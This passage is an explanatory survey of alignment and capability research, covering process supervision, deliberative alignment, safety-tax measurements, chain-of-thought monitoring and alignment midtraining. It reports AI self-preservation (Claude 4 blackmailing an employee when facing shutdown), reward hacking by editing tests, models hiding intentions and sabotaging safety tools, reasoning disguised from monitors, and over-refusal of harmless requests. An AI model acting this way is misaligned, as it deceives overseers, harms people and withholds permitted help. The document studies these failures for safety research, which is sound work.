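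Ngo placed capability research near the top left and alignment research near the bottom right, with a spectrum in between, though he admitted that the exact placing was subjective. He compared the horizontal direction to computer security. In principle all programmers could build secure software, but in practice it takes different skills and rarely happens unless it is a team's main job. He justified the vertical direction by arguing that behaviour alone doesn't reveal motives. He likened most machine-learning researchers to the psychologists of the 1950s who studied rewards and punishments and refused to speculate about minds.

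Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, agreed with the general direction but proposed different terms. She would ask whether research explains the underlying mechanism, since a researcher can look inside a network and still learn only that changing some setting improves the score. She also preferred to ask whether a method is robust or fragile. Fragile methods are fine where people can tolerate failures and fix them as they occur, but not where a single failure is unacceptable. She added that alignment research should make precise claims and study people as well as machines, because people are often confused about what they want.

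Kosoy accepted that research with all these qualities could still advance capabilities. But she argued that research with the opposite qualities is a worse choice, because it is often enough to advance capabilities and unlikely to be enough for alignment.

The history supports her caution. The designers of H3 and Hyena used findings from mechanistic interpretability, which is in the bottom row of Ngo's grid. MIRI stopped publishing its theory, which is in the bottom right-hand corner, because it feared helping capability researchers. The grid classifies research by what researchers are trying to understand, which does not reliably predict who will use the results. It also treats adversarial robustness as one category, although the 2024 study found that benchmarks in that category behaved in opposite ways.

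One reader proposed a simpler definition, that alignment research is research whose main goal is to make AI aligned. Ngo objected that classifying a paper would then require investigating the researcher's motives. He mentioned Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and seems motivated by curiosity about neural networks as well as concern about alignment. Ngo also suspected that some of the people who train Anthropic's largest models do so to study their safety, so a test of motives would count them as alignment researchers. The reader replied that people usually state their motives, but Ngo feared that funders would then give grants to whoever used the right words.

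Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, distinguishes alignment research from mainstream AI research by the evidence their claims need. Mainstream researchers show that a system can do something, and usually report its average performance, whereas alignment researchers have to show that a system won't do something, even when an opponent provokes it, and put a limit on the worst case. They should therefore care mainly about the 0.1% of cases in which a system fails, even if its 99.9% success rate would be excellent for most purposes.

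This is much harder to show. If a system passes all of n independent tests, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Passing three thousand tests would support a rate below one in a thousand, and a rate below one in a million would take three million. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Navaie points out that an advanced model might hide its faults during testing, in which case passing would be weak evidence of safety. He mentions the aviation industry's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but only as an analogy, since nobody has the data to calculate such a figure for AI.

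Navaie therefore proposes a code of eight principles for alignment research. Among other things, researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, publish their failures, and have at least one independent group try to break any major safety claim. He also wants them to release code, data and models, which is nearly the opposite of what Soares recommended for interpretability. Navaie allows exceptions for dangerous information, as long as researchers list what they are withholding and justify it.

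This is a clear enough account of what alignment researchers should do, but only some of them do it. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none mentioned an independent check of its main claim. The four papers on robustness and on deliberately attacking models reported worst-case or adversarial results, but the four on RLHF and the two on mechanistic interpretability did not. The sample is tiny and he coded it alone. Still, the RLHF papers in it supported their claims in much the same way as mainstream AI papers do.

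## Reasoning models and the cost of alignment (2023 to 2026)

In early RLHF, people and reward models judged a model's finished answers. Language models do better at mathematics and logic when they first write out their working, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers could reward this working too, and from 2024 they trained models to produce much more of it. This changed how alignment and capability research could help each other, and led to new disputes about what developers must give up to align a model.

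### Rewarding the steps

Outcome supervision trains a reward model to predict whether a solution's final answer is right, while process supervision trains it to judge each step. Alignment researchers had a reason to prefer process supervision, since outcome supervision rewards a model for reaching the right answer even when its reasoning is bad.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, including Leike, Schulman and Sutskever, compared the two methods on MATH, a collection of hard competition problems. A version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote many solutions to each problem, the reward model chose the one it rated highest, and a program checked that solution's final answer. The team never trained GPT-4 on the ratings, so the experiment tests how well a reward model recognises good solutions, but not what happens to a model that learns from it.

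For process supervision, contractors labelled each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The team used about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A reward model learns little from obvious errors, so the contractors mostly saw solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions in roughly this way cut the number of labels needed for the same performance by a factor of about 2.6.

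The reward model scores a whole solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step is correct. A solution with five steps at 98% each scores 0.90. If one of those steps gets only 30%, the score drops to 0.28.

The reward model trained with process supervision picked a correct solution to 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat the one trained with outcome supervision however many solutions they had to choose from, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. The team also tested both models on 234 questions from exams too recent for GPT-4 to have seen, with 100 solutions to each question. The process-supervised model was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

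These comparisons were not quite fair, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. The team therefore ran a second experiment on small models, using the large process-supervised model in place of human labellers so that both methods could learn from identical solutions. Process supervision still did better at every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues explain that most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so a reward model learns little from a label that only marks an attempt as wrong, and more from one that shows where the mistake is.

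They also argued that the result was good for safety. Process supervision rewards reasoning that people have approved, whereas a model rewarded only for outcomes might learn to exploit whatever the check misses. They concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, which could encourage companies to adopt it, but they did not know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

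The experiment showed that process supervision leads to more correct answers, which supports the capability half of this claim, but it did not test whether any system behaved more safely. In mathematics, a step that people approve of is usually a correct step, so safety and capability were unlikely to conflict.

Other researchers soon used process supervision simply to make models better at mathematics, and looked for ways to avoid paying people to label steps. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) develops one method, which has a model continue from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes its labels from proofs that a computer has checked.

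### Rewarding checkable answers

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1's benchmark scores, and explained how it had built the model. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attributes R1's performance to large-scale reinforcement learning with rewards set by fixed rules.

This training resembles RLHF without the reward model. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks them. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one. For programming, it runs the code on a set of tests. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each answer's reward, r, with the rest of its group:

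advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem. Two are right and earn 1 point each, and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

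Reinforcement learning on checkable answers developed as capability work, to raise scores in mathematics and programming. It needs no human preferences, and it avoids a weakness of RLHF, which is that a model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that process supervision shares this weakness. A program that compares two numbers is much harder to exploit, although models have cheated on other automatic checks.

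This was the wrong choice according to the safety argument of 2023, because it rewards a right answer however the model reached it. It also partly reversed the direction in which methods passed between the two communities. Alignment researchers had developed RLHF, which made products more useful, but this time capability researchers had developed a new kind of model and alignment researchers had to find out how to make it safe.

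### Reasoning about written rules

OpenAI responded by using the model's new ability to reason. *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes how the company trained o1 and its successors to think about safety rules before answering.

OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data. It then gives this model requests that raise safety issues, together with the text of the relevant rules, and the model reasons about the rules before it answers. A reward model that is also given the rules filters the results. OpenAI then removes the rules from the requests and trains the model to imitate the remaining examples, so that it memorizes the rules. Finally, reinforcement learning with the same reward model improves how the model applies them. Nobody has to write or label the example answers, which saves much of the labour RLHF requires.

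Earlier methods also had written rules, but only the judges saw them. In RLHF the judges are people, and in constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, an AI model judges answers by a list of principles. The model in training has to infer the rules from these judgments, whereas a model trained with deliberative alignment can recall the rules themselves. In one example, a user wrote to o1 in a simple letter code, asking for a way to pay that the police couldn't trace. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message, identified the code as a trick and worked out which rule applied, and it then refused the request.

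In its system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) compared the model with GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning. The comparison includes needless refusals of harmless requests that look suspicious, such as how to kill a Python process.

| Requests | What OpenAI counted | GPT-4o (%) | o1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests | Unsafe answers | 28.7 | 8.0 |
| Toxic conversations with real users | Unsafe answers | 5.5 | 2.0 |
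| Harmless requests that look suspicious (XSTest) | Refusals | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Harmful requests with images | Unsafe answers | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Harmless requests with images | Refusals | 52.0 | 4.0 |

On text, o1 gave far fewer unsafe answers and refused slightly fewer harmless requests. With images, it was slightly less safe but much less likely to refuse harmless requests. But the two models differ in many ways besides deliberative alignment, so the table does not isolate the effect of the method.

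The method may also depend on how well a model reasons. *STAIR* (2025) reports an attempt to reproduce it on small open models. The models refused more of the plainly harmful questions but remained vulnerable to jailbreaks, perhaps because they reasoned less well or because the attempt left out the reinforcement learning. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 open models, the three safest were reasoning models. Two of them came from OpenAI, however, so the company's safety training may explain their scores just as well as reasoning does.

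OpenAI called deliberative alignment an encouraging example of how better capabilities can improve safety. It later built on the method when training GPT-5 to be as helpful as safety allowed, and reported gains in both safety and helpfulness.

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi agreed that the method works well for getting a model to follow a content policy, but he would be very frightened if it were OpenAI's main alignment strategy. The method helps a model that already has good aims avoid mistakes, but if the model has other aims, better reasoning only helps it pursue them. He also worried that the training uses AI to judge AI and people check the results only afterwards, so an early error could grow. Byrnes had made a similar point about competence and compassion. o1's refusal rates do not resolve this concern, because they measure how the model responds to forbidden requests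 and not what it is trying to do.

### The case for a negative tax

Shortly after o1's release, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, argued that researchers should look for methods with a negative alignment tax, meaning methods that make models more capable as well as better aligned. Researchers had usually treated a tax of zero as the best case. AE Studio expected companies to keep building more powerful AI whatever anyone else wanted, because so much money depends on it. Companies would adopt these methods out of self-interest, and might then not use a more dangerous way to get the same ability. In AE Studio's view, the ideal method would remove the risk of extinction and improve models so much that no competitor could do without it.

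AE Studio's main example was RLHF, which the leading laboratories had adopted largely because they needed it to compete. The company also cited process supervision. It hoped to build something like empathy into AI systems, so that they would give weight to what other people want. It did not favour rushing ahead with capabilities in the meantime, and it accepted that safetywashing was a problem.

Readers raised several objections, most importantly that "alignment tax" can mean either how much usefulness alignment work takes away on average or how much harder it is to build safe advanced AI than dangerous advanced AI. The first can be negative while the second is positive. Suppose dangerous advanced AI would cost $100 billion to build and safe advanced AI $150 billion. An alignment method that improves every model might cut $20 billion from both. Companies would gladly adopt it, but safe AI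 would still cost $50 billion more, and dangerous AI would be cheaper to build than before.

AE Studio accepted the distinction and replied that it wanted methods so useful that companies would choose them over less safe ways to gain the same ability. Such a method would narrow the gap, but nobody has shown that RLHF or process supervision does.

Other readers doubted that alignment was what made RLHF profitable. The people who compare answers usually reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, and if a company told them to ignore harmlessness, the model would probably become more useful to its customers. In one reader's example of a real alignment tax, the unaligned model would sometimes write professional code with a carefully hidden back door, while the aligned model would reliably write beginner's code without one. On this view, GPT-4's greater usefulness after RLHF mostly shows that it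 now answers the question.

Alignment work that improves a model can still have an opportunity cost. If the company knew a cheaper way to gain the same capability, it spent the extra money on alignment.

AE Studio called o1 the strongest evidence so far that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and capability. But one commenter pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied training o1 this way.

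### What safety training cost

Huang and colleagues measured the tax on reasoning models directly. Their main model, s1.1-32B, was an open 32-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating written-out solutions. They trained it on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they created, pairs each harmful question with a short stock thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of thought. The first three columns give accuracy on mathematics and science tests, and the last gives the share of harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

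| Stage of training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain as well | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal instead | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Learning to reason had made the model much less safe. DirectRefusal almost eliminated the harmful answers, but it left the model worse at these tests than it had been before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered the test scores less, but it also prevented fewer harmful answers.

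Huang and colleagues concluded that this trade-off seems unavoidable if safety training comes after reasoning training. However, their procedure was harsher than a company's would be. They trained only on safety examples, whereas DeepSeek's final training stage for R1 aimed to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together.

Training on SafeChain lowered a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only one point. Another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so Huang and colleagues suspected that a model's score drops less when the training examples resemble its own writing.

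Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before training the model, they asked it to put each safety example into its own words. They kept the original if the new version exceeded 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it. With 600 examples in total, accuracy after training rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the share of reworded examples increased from 0% to 100%.

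*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed the rewards instead. The model earns points for recognising whether a request is harmful, keeping harmful material out of both its reasoning and its answer, making the two agree, and offering useful advice when it refuses. In the same training run, it also solves mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers.

At each training step there are thus two gradients, which are lists of the small changes to the network that would most improve safety (g_s) and reasoning (g_r). If they conflict, the method removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning:

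new g_s = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / |g_r|²] g_r.

For example, suppose a network has only two parameters, and reasoning improves along g_r = (1, 0) and safety along g_s = (−3, 4). The product g_s · g_r is −3, so the formula adds 3 × (1, 0) to the safety change and leaves (0, 4). The model still becomes safer, but its reasoning no longer gets worse. This is exactly true only for very small steps, and real training takes larger ones.

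The next table gives average scores before and after safety training. Higher is better in every column. The two teams used different tests, so scores cannot be compared between teams.

| Team | Model | Safety training | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 38.3 | 99.5 |
| | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, reworded | 57.8 | 48.7 | 38.3 | 96.3 |
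| | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | 27.6 | 97.0 |
| | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal, reworded | 68.4 | 60.1 | 27.6 | 93.9 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | SAVeR² | 45.9 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 82.7 |
| | DeepSeek distilled, 7B | SAVeR² | 65.5 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 92.8 |
| | DeepSeek distilled, 14B | SAVeR² | 73.4 | 73.8 | 60.8 | 94.3 |

(Sun and colleagues print 65.8 as the 14B model's safety score before training, but the individual results average 60.8.)

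Rewording recovered most of the loss. When Xie and colleagues trained only a small add-on and left the original network fixed, the reworded examples raised the 7B model's safety score to 98.7 and even raised its reasoning score slightly, to 59.2.

SAVeR² left the average reasoning score about the same. Sun and colleagues' claim that it effectively eliminates the tax is slightly too strong, because the 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7. Gains on other tests offset this drop in the average. When they applied the method to the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. *AdvChain* (2025) reports similarly small changes from another method, at most two points in either direction on mathematics and programming.

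Safety training can also make models refuse harmless requests, which tests of reasoning don't measure. s1.1-7B answered every harmless request in XSTest before safety training with DirectRefusal, but only half of them afterward. On three similar tests, SAVeR² raised the share of harmless requests that Sun and colleagues' 7B model refused from 5% to 48%. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered the rate to 22%, which was better than most rival methods but still far more than a company would want in a product.

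Xie and colleagues also found that ten DirectRefusal examples improved safety almost as much as the full set of a thousand, with average safety scores of 89.3 and 99.5 respectively. They infer that the model could already recognise harmful requests and needed little training to refuse them. If so, much of the damage to reasoning comes from training that the model hardly needs.

### When alignment costs and when it pays

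Whether alignment training lowers or raises a model's ability depends partly on its size. In Anthropic's RLHF experiments of 2022, small models lost ability and large ones gained some. The pattern is weaker among reasoning models. On the three tests that Xie and colleagues gave to both a 7B and a 32B model, training on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered the 7B model's score by an average of 47 points and the 32B model's by 26. But the larger model lost more on GPQA.

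The choice of training examples can matter more than their number. s1.1-32B lost 31 points after training on one set of 1,000 examples and 7 after training on another. The same examples can also have very different effects on different models. *STAR-1* (2025) introduced an open set of 1,000 safety examples modelled on deliberative alignment. After training on it, s1.1-7B lost 17 points in Xie and colleagues' tests, but the three DeepSeek models in the table lost only 2 to 5 points in Sun and colleagues' tests.

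Much of the disagreement, though, is about what counts as alignment. If it includes giving helpful answers or correct steps in a proof, the tax will nearly always be negative, because capability tests measure the same things. If it means refusing harmful requests, the tax in these experiments ranges from about zero to severe, and careful methods bring it close to zero, though the models still refuse some harmless requests. If it means getting a system to try to do what people intend in cases they cannot check, nobody can measure the tax yet, because no method is known to achieve this.

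### Reasoning that people can read

People might be able to check more of those cases by reading the model's chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, urged developers not to lose this opportunity by accident. The group came from organizations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and several nonprofits. Sutskever and Schulman, who had both left OpenAI by then, endorsed the paper.

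Its argument starts from the design of the transformer. Information passes through the network's layers in one direction, so a late layer's result can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as text and reads it again. A long series of steps that depend on one another must therefore pass through the chain of thought. People can usually understand the chain of thought because models learn language from human writing. Models have written "Let's hack" before cheating on a task, and a second AI system can flag such remarks. This doesn't catch everything, since a model may do simpler reasoning without writing it down, or may learn to disguise its reasoning.

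The ability to monitor a model's reasoning was largely an unplanned by-product of capability research. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards only the result, so a model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent. In 2023, ignoring the reasoning had seemed a fault of outcome supervision, but it turned out to be useful for monitoring.

Developers could also lose readable reasoning through changes unrelated to safety. Much more reinforcement learning might push the reasoning away from ordinary English, and a penalty on length might make models skip important steps. Some researchers are working on designs that reason in numbers inside the network, without having to write anything down. If such a design were cheaper or more capable, a company that kept to readable reasoning would incur an alignment tax.

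Safety training can do the same damage. Korbak and colleagues list process supervision among the risks, for much the same reason that Jha and colleagues were wary of training on written reasoning. SAVeR² rewards harmless-looking reasoning, and deliberative alignment trains models on approved chains of thought. Korbak and colleagues think a large gain in alignment might still justify a small loss of monitorability, and they ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them before training or releasing a model. Newer models are increasingly able to solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which has since cast doubt on how long monitoring will remain useful. However, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that developers may be able to preserve monitorability by training for it.

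## Alignment becomes part of building the model (2025 and 2026)

Until 2025, companies mostly aligned models after pretraining, through RLHF or later methods such as deliberative alignment. Anthropic found a weakness in this approach when it tested Claude 4, its 2025 model family, as an agent with tools. When a fictional company was about to shut it down, the model sometimes blackmailed an employee over his affair.

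Nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour had consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that this training did not prepare the model for the test, so the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, probably in large part from science fiction. In a similar test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

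Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation in scenarios similar to the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens of such examples it fell to about 1%. The team did equally well with just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. These conversations look much less like the test, so the model is less likely to have learned only how to pass it.

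Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those used to test for blackmail, and it almost stopped blackmailing people. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

### Documents about well-behaved AIs

If models revert to what they learned in pretraining, developers can also try to change what models learn at that stage. In alignment midtraining, a developer takes a pretrained model and continues training it on documents about how AIs behave or should behave. Other language models write these documents in the style of news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and stories. The model learns to predict them like any other text and then goes through post-training. To test whether the documents helped, researchers compare this model with one that had the same post-training but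 wasn't trained on the documents.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on 4,174 questions in which an AI can choose a good or a bad action. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. On questions based on articles about AI safety, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. The rate was 9% when documents about AIs choosing well made up about 1% of the training text, and 31% when most of the text about AI was removed.

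Tice and colleagues had based the documents on these same questions, which made the test easier. But the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions drawn from textbooks, for which they had written no documents.

The documents still worked when the team added them only in the last 1% of training. After post-training, these models chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models that had seen the documents throughout training. A company could therefore try the method on a model it has already pretrained. The average score on seven benchmarks of general ability fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The largest drop was on a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 66% to 55%. The team trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

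These models were small, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning on checkable answers. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a tougher test on a reasoning model similar to the company's o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about AIs behaving well (about 340 million tokens), a second on as many documents about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three then had the same post-training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training, which could have obscured the documents' effect. They scored about the same on GPQA and on programming contest problems, so the documents did no measurable harm to general ability.

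The three copies ranked in the expected order on the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, but their scores were closer together than those of Tice and colleagues' models. The copy trained on text about good AIs and the one trained on text about bad AIs mostly scored alike on seven tests of behaviour in conversation, and both did at least as well as the third. Average scores did not differ significantly on tests in which the model acted as an agent.

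Training on documents about good AIs made blackmail rarer and improved scores on a test of concern for people's well-being. The copy trained on documents about bad AIs also improved on both measures, and it improved more on the well-being test. Without that comparison, OpenAI might have credited the good examples. OpenAI suggests that documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behave. It also warns that such documents might teach a model to recognise tests.

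Anthropic had more success with different documents. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on texts about Claude's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. With enough of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and some showed a character setting boundaries or staying calm, but they were not about blackmail.

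The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict OpenAI's result. However, Anthropic's reinforcement learning in this experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. The two studies also used different documents, so comparing them does not show why their results differed. Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Opus 4.5.

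### How easily later training undoes it

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li and colleagues, 2026), which Kutasov co-wrote, uses documents based on a model specification, a company's written rules for its models. The researchers found that these documents can influence what a model learns from later examples that fit more than one set of values. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) observed the same effect and looked for conditions under which it disappears.

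The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns trading crews to voyages. The AI could follow a charter, whose rules share out the work fairly without reference to cost, or pick the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter. Then they showed it 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Another copy, trained on text about profit-seeking AIs and then shown the same 8,192 decisions, picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

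Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the decisions (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still recited and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so anyone who tested it only by talking to it would have missed the change.

They also tested whether a model would follow two of the charter's clauses that were covered in documents but never practised in later training. Training on those documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the two clauses from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the documents described the clauses without showing an AI applying them.

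Nobody knows how well these results apply to commercial models. The setting is artificial, most results come from a single training run, and the researchers expect companies to have better methods than the published ones. But a company could easily train on a few hundred conflicting examples by accident, because reinforcement learning sometimes rewards a model for cheating.

### Reward hacking and how it spreads

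Developers often reward a coding agent for passing a set of tests. The agent can pass them by repairing the program or by editing the tests so that the broken program passes. Editing the tests is a form of reward hacking, and both capability and alignment researchers have a reason to prevent it. Capability researchers want a product that works for customers, and alignment researchers want the agent to do what its developers intended, not just what the reward measured.

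Researchers can measure cheating by giving a model impossible tasks, because it can pass the tests only by cheating. OpenAI did this in its midtraining study, where some tasks required a program to run faster than is possible and others required a solution shorter than any correct one could be.

In November 2025, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit, published experiments on how learning to cheat affects a model's other behavior. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. Anthropic had used these tasks in developing Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. The model then hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody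 had trained or instructed it to do so.

A plausible explanation is that people associate cheating with other kinds of dishonesty in their writing. Training that rewards a model for cheating may therefore strengthen a generally dishonest character as well as the habit of cheating.

Stricter instructions not to cheat made the spread worse. This makes sense if the model cheats anyway, because it then also learns to defy its instructions. A remedy called inoculation prompting reduced the spread. During training, developers tell the model that cheating is acceptable, so a model that cheats is still following instructions. *Inoculation Prompting*, which the UK AI Security Institute lists among its research from October 2025, had already reported that deliberately drawing out a trait during training can suppress it when the model is in use.

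thezvi, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, admits that the remedy sounds insane but thinks it is sound. He argues that people and models can both learn how to do something bad without becoming inclined to do it, as long as the two remain distinct. He doubts that inoculation will fully work on sufficiently advanced AI, though he expects the problem it treats to change by then as well.

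Anthropic's researchers had given their model hints about cheating, and few outsiders can repeat an experiment on a company's own training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute report some of the same spread from cheating to other misaligned behavior outside a commercial training system, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They have released their code and models.

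Inoculation is more useful to alignment researchers than to product teams. It limits what a model learns from cheating but does not correct the faulty task that rewarded it, so a customer may still get code that only appears to work. Correcting the tasks would help both groups. Documents about good behaviour are no substitute for those corrections, since Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that encourage it.

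Reinforcement learning can also reward good behaviour directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic situations that called for them. They report improvements on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover.

### Is alignment a capability?

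Some researchers have concluded that alignment should no longer count as a separate goal. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, describe safety as a "foundational capability" of language models. They argue that answering safely takes the same skills as answering well, namely understanding what the user wants, applying relevant knowledge and thinking through the consequences. For example, helping people recover their own accounts requires knowledge of how logins work and who should have control. The same knowledge helps a model detect attempts to get into someone else's account.

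In October 2026 they tested a form of midtraining based on this idea. They started with 185,000 requests, about a quarter of them harmful. For each request, the model being trained wrote a document setting out the goal, the relevant facts, the possible consequences and the best way to respond, followed by its reasoning and an answer. It followed the same steps for harmless mathematics problems and attempts to steal passwords. A second model rejected poor results, and the first model then trained on the remaining documents, which came to about 200 million tokens.

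The table shows scores for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after a final fine-tuning stage. In one version of that stage, half the examples concerned safety, and in the other none did. The attack rate is the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. The general score averages seven benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which Ren and colleagues examined as a safety benchmark in 2024.

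| Training before the final stage | Attack rate, half safety examples (%) | General score, half safety examples | Attack rate, no safety examples (%) | General score, no safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 12.6 | 73.6 | 11.6 | 70.7 |
| Pretraining only, with final examples written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.5 | 78.3 | 20.4 | 77.6 |
| Tice and colleagues' documents | 4.6 | 76.0 | 18.0 | 76.8 |
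| Safety mid-training | 3.4 | 78.1 | 5.1 | 78.2 |

Safety mid-training reduced harmful answers with little or no loss of general ability, and most of the reduction remained when the final stage contained no safety examples. The documents from *Alignment Pretraining* helped nearly as much when the final stage included safety examples. Without those examples, the model trained on the documents gave harmful answers more often (18.0%) than the model in the first row, which had no mid-training (11.6%).

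Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the stage of training matters by using the same reasoning examples on a 4-billion-parameter model, either in midtraining or in ordinary fine-tuning. The attack rate was 7.5% with midtraining and 22.8% with fine-tuning, and the general scores were 74.7 and 68.9. The balance of examples also mattered. A model trained only on harmful requests gave no harmful answers, but it refused many harmless requests and did worse on general tests.

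*Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an essay written partly to recruit capability researchers, makes the weaker claim that the two fields overlap and that some research advances both. It gives RLHF, factual accuracy and process supervision as examples, and adds that alignment work can help a company launch products. The claim that the fields overlap is easier to defend than the claim that safety is a capability, because a problem can interest both fields without being the same problem for each.

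*Safety Mid-Training* supports the stronger claim mainly for refusing harmful requests. A model has to recognise a harmful request before it can refuse it, and that takes understanding and knowledge. But as Byrnes argued, an agent can have both and still not care what people want.

Baines and colleagues saw something like this when they replaced their fine-tuning examples with reinforcement learning. The model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting phrases from it, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. They could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

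### Hubinger's case that the hard part is still ahead

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks most current language models are fairly well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he says he would probably rather see the values of Claude 3 Opus fully worked out and acted on than those of a typical person, though he calls it a close decision. He is still very worried about future models because he thinks today's models have hardly tested the difficult parts of alignment.

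Supervising systems that are smarter than their supervisors is one difficult part of alignment. When people can read a record of what a model did and recognise the mistakes, they can correct the training and try again. Hubinger thinks they can still do this with current models, whose records may be very long but can be understood by people. Once people can't tell a model's good work from bad, they lose the information they need to improve the training.

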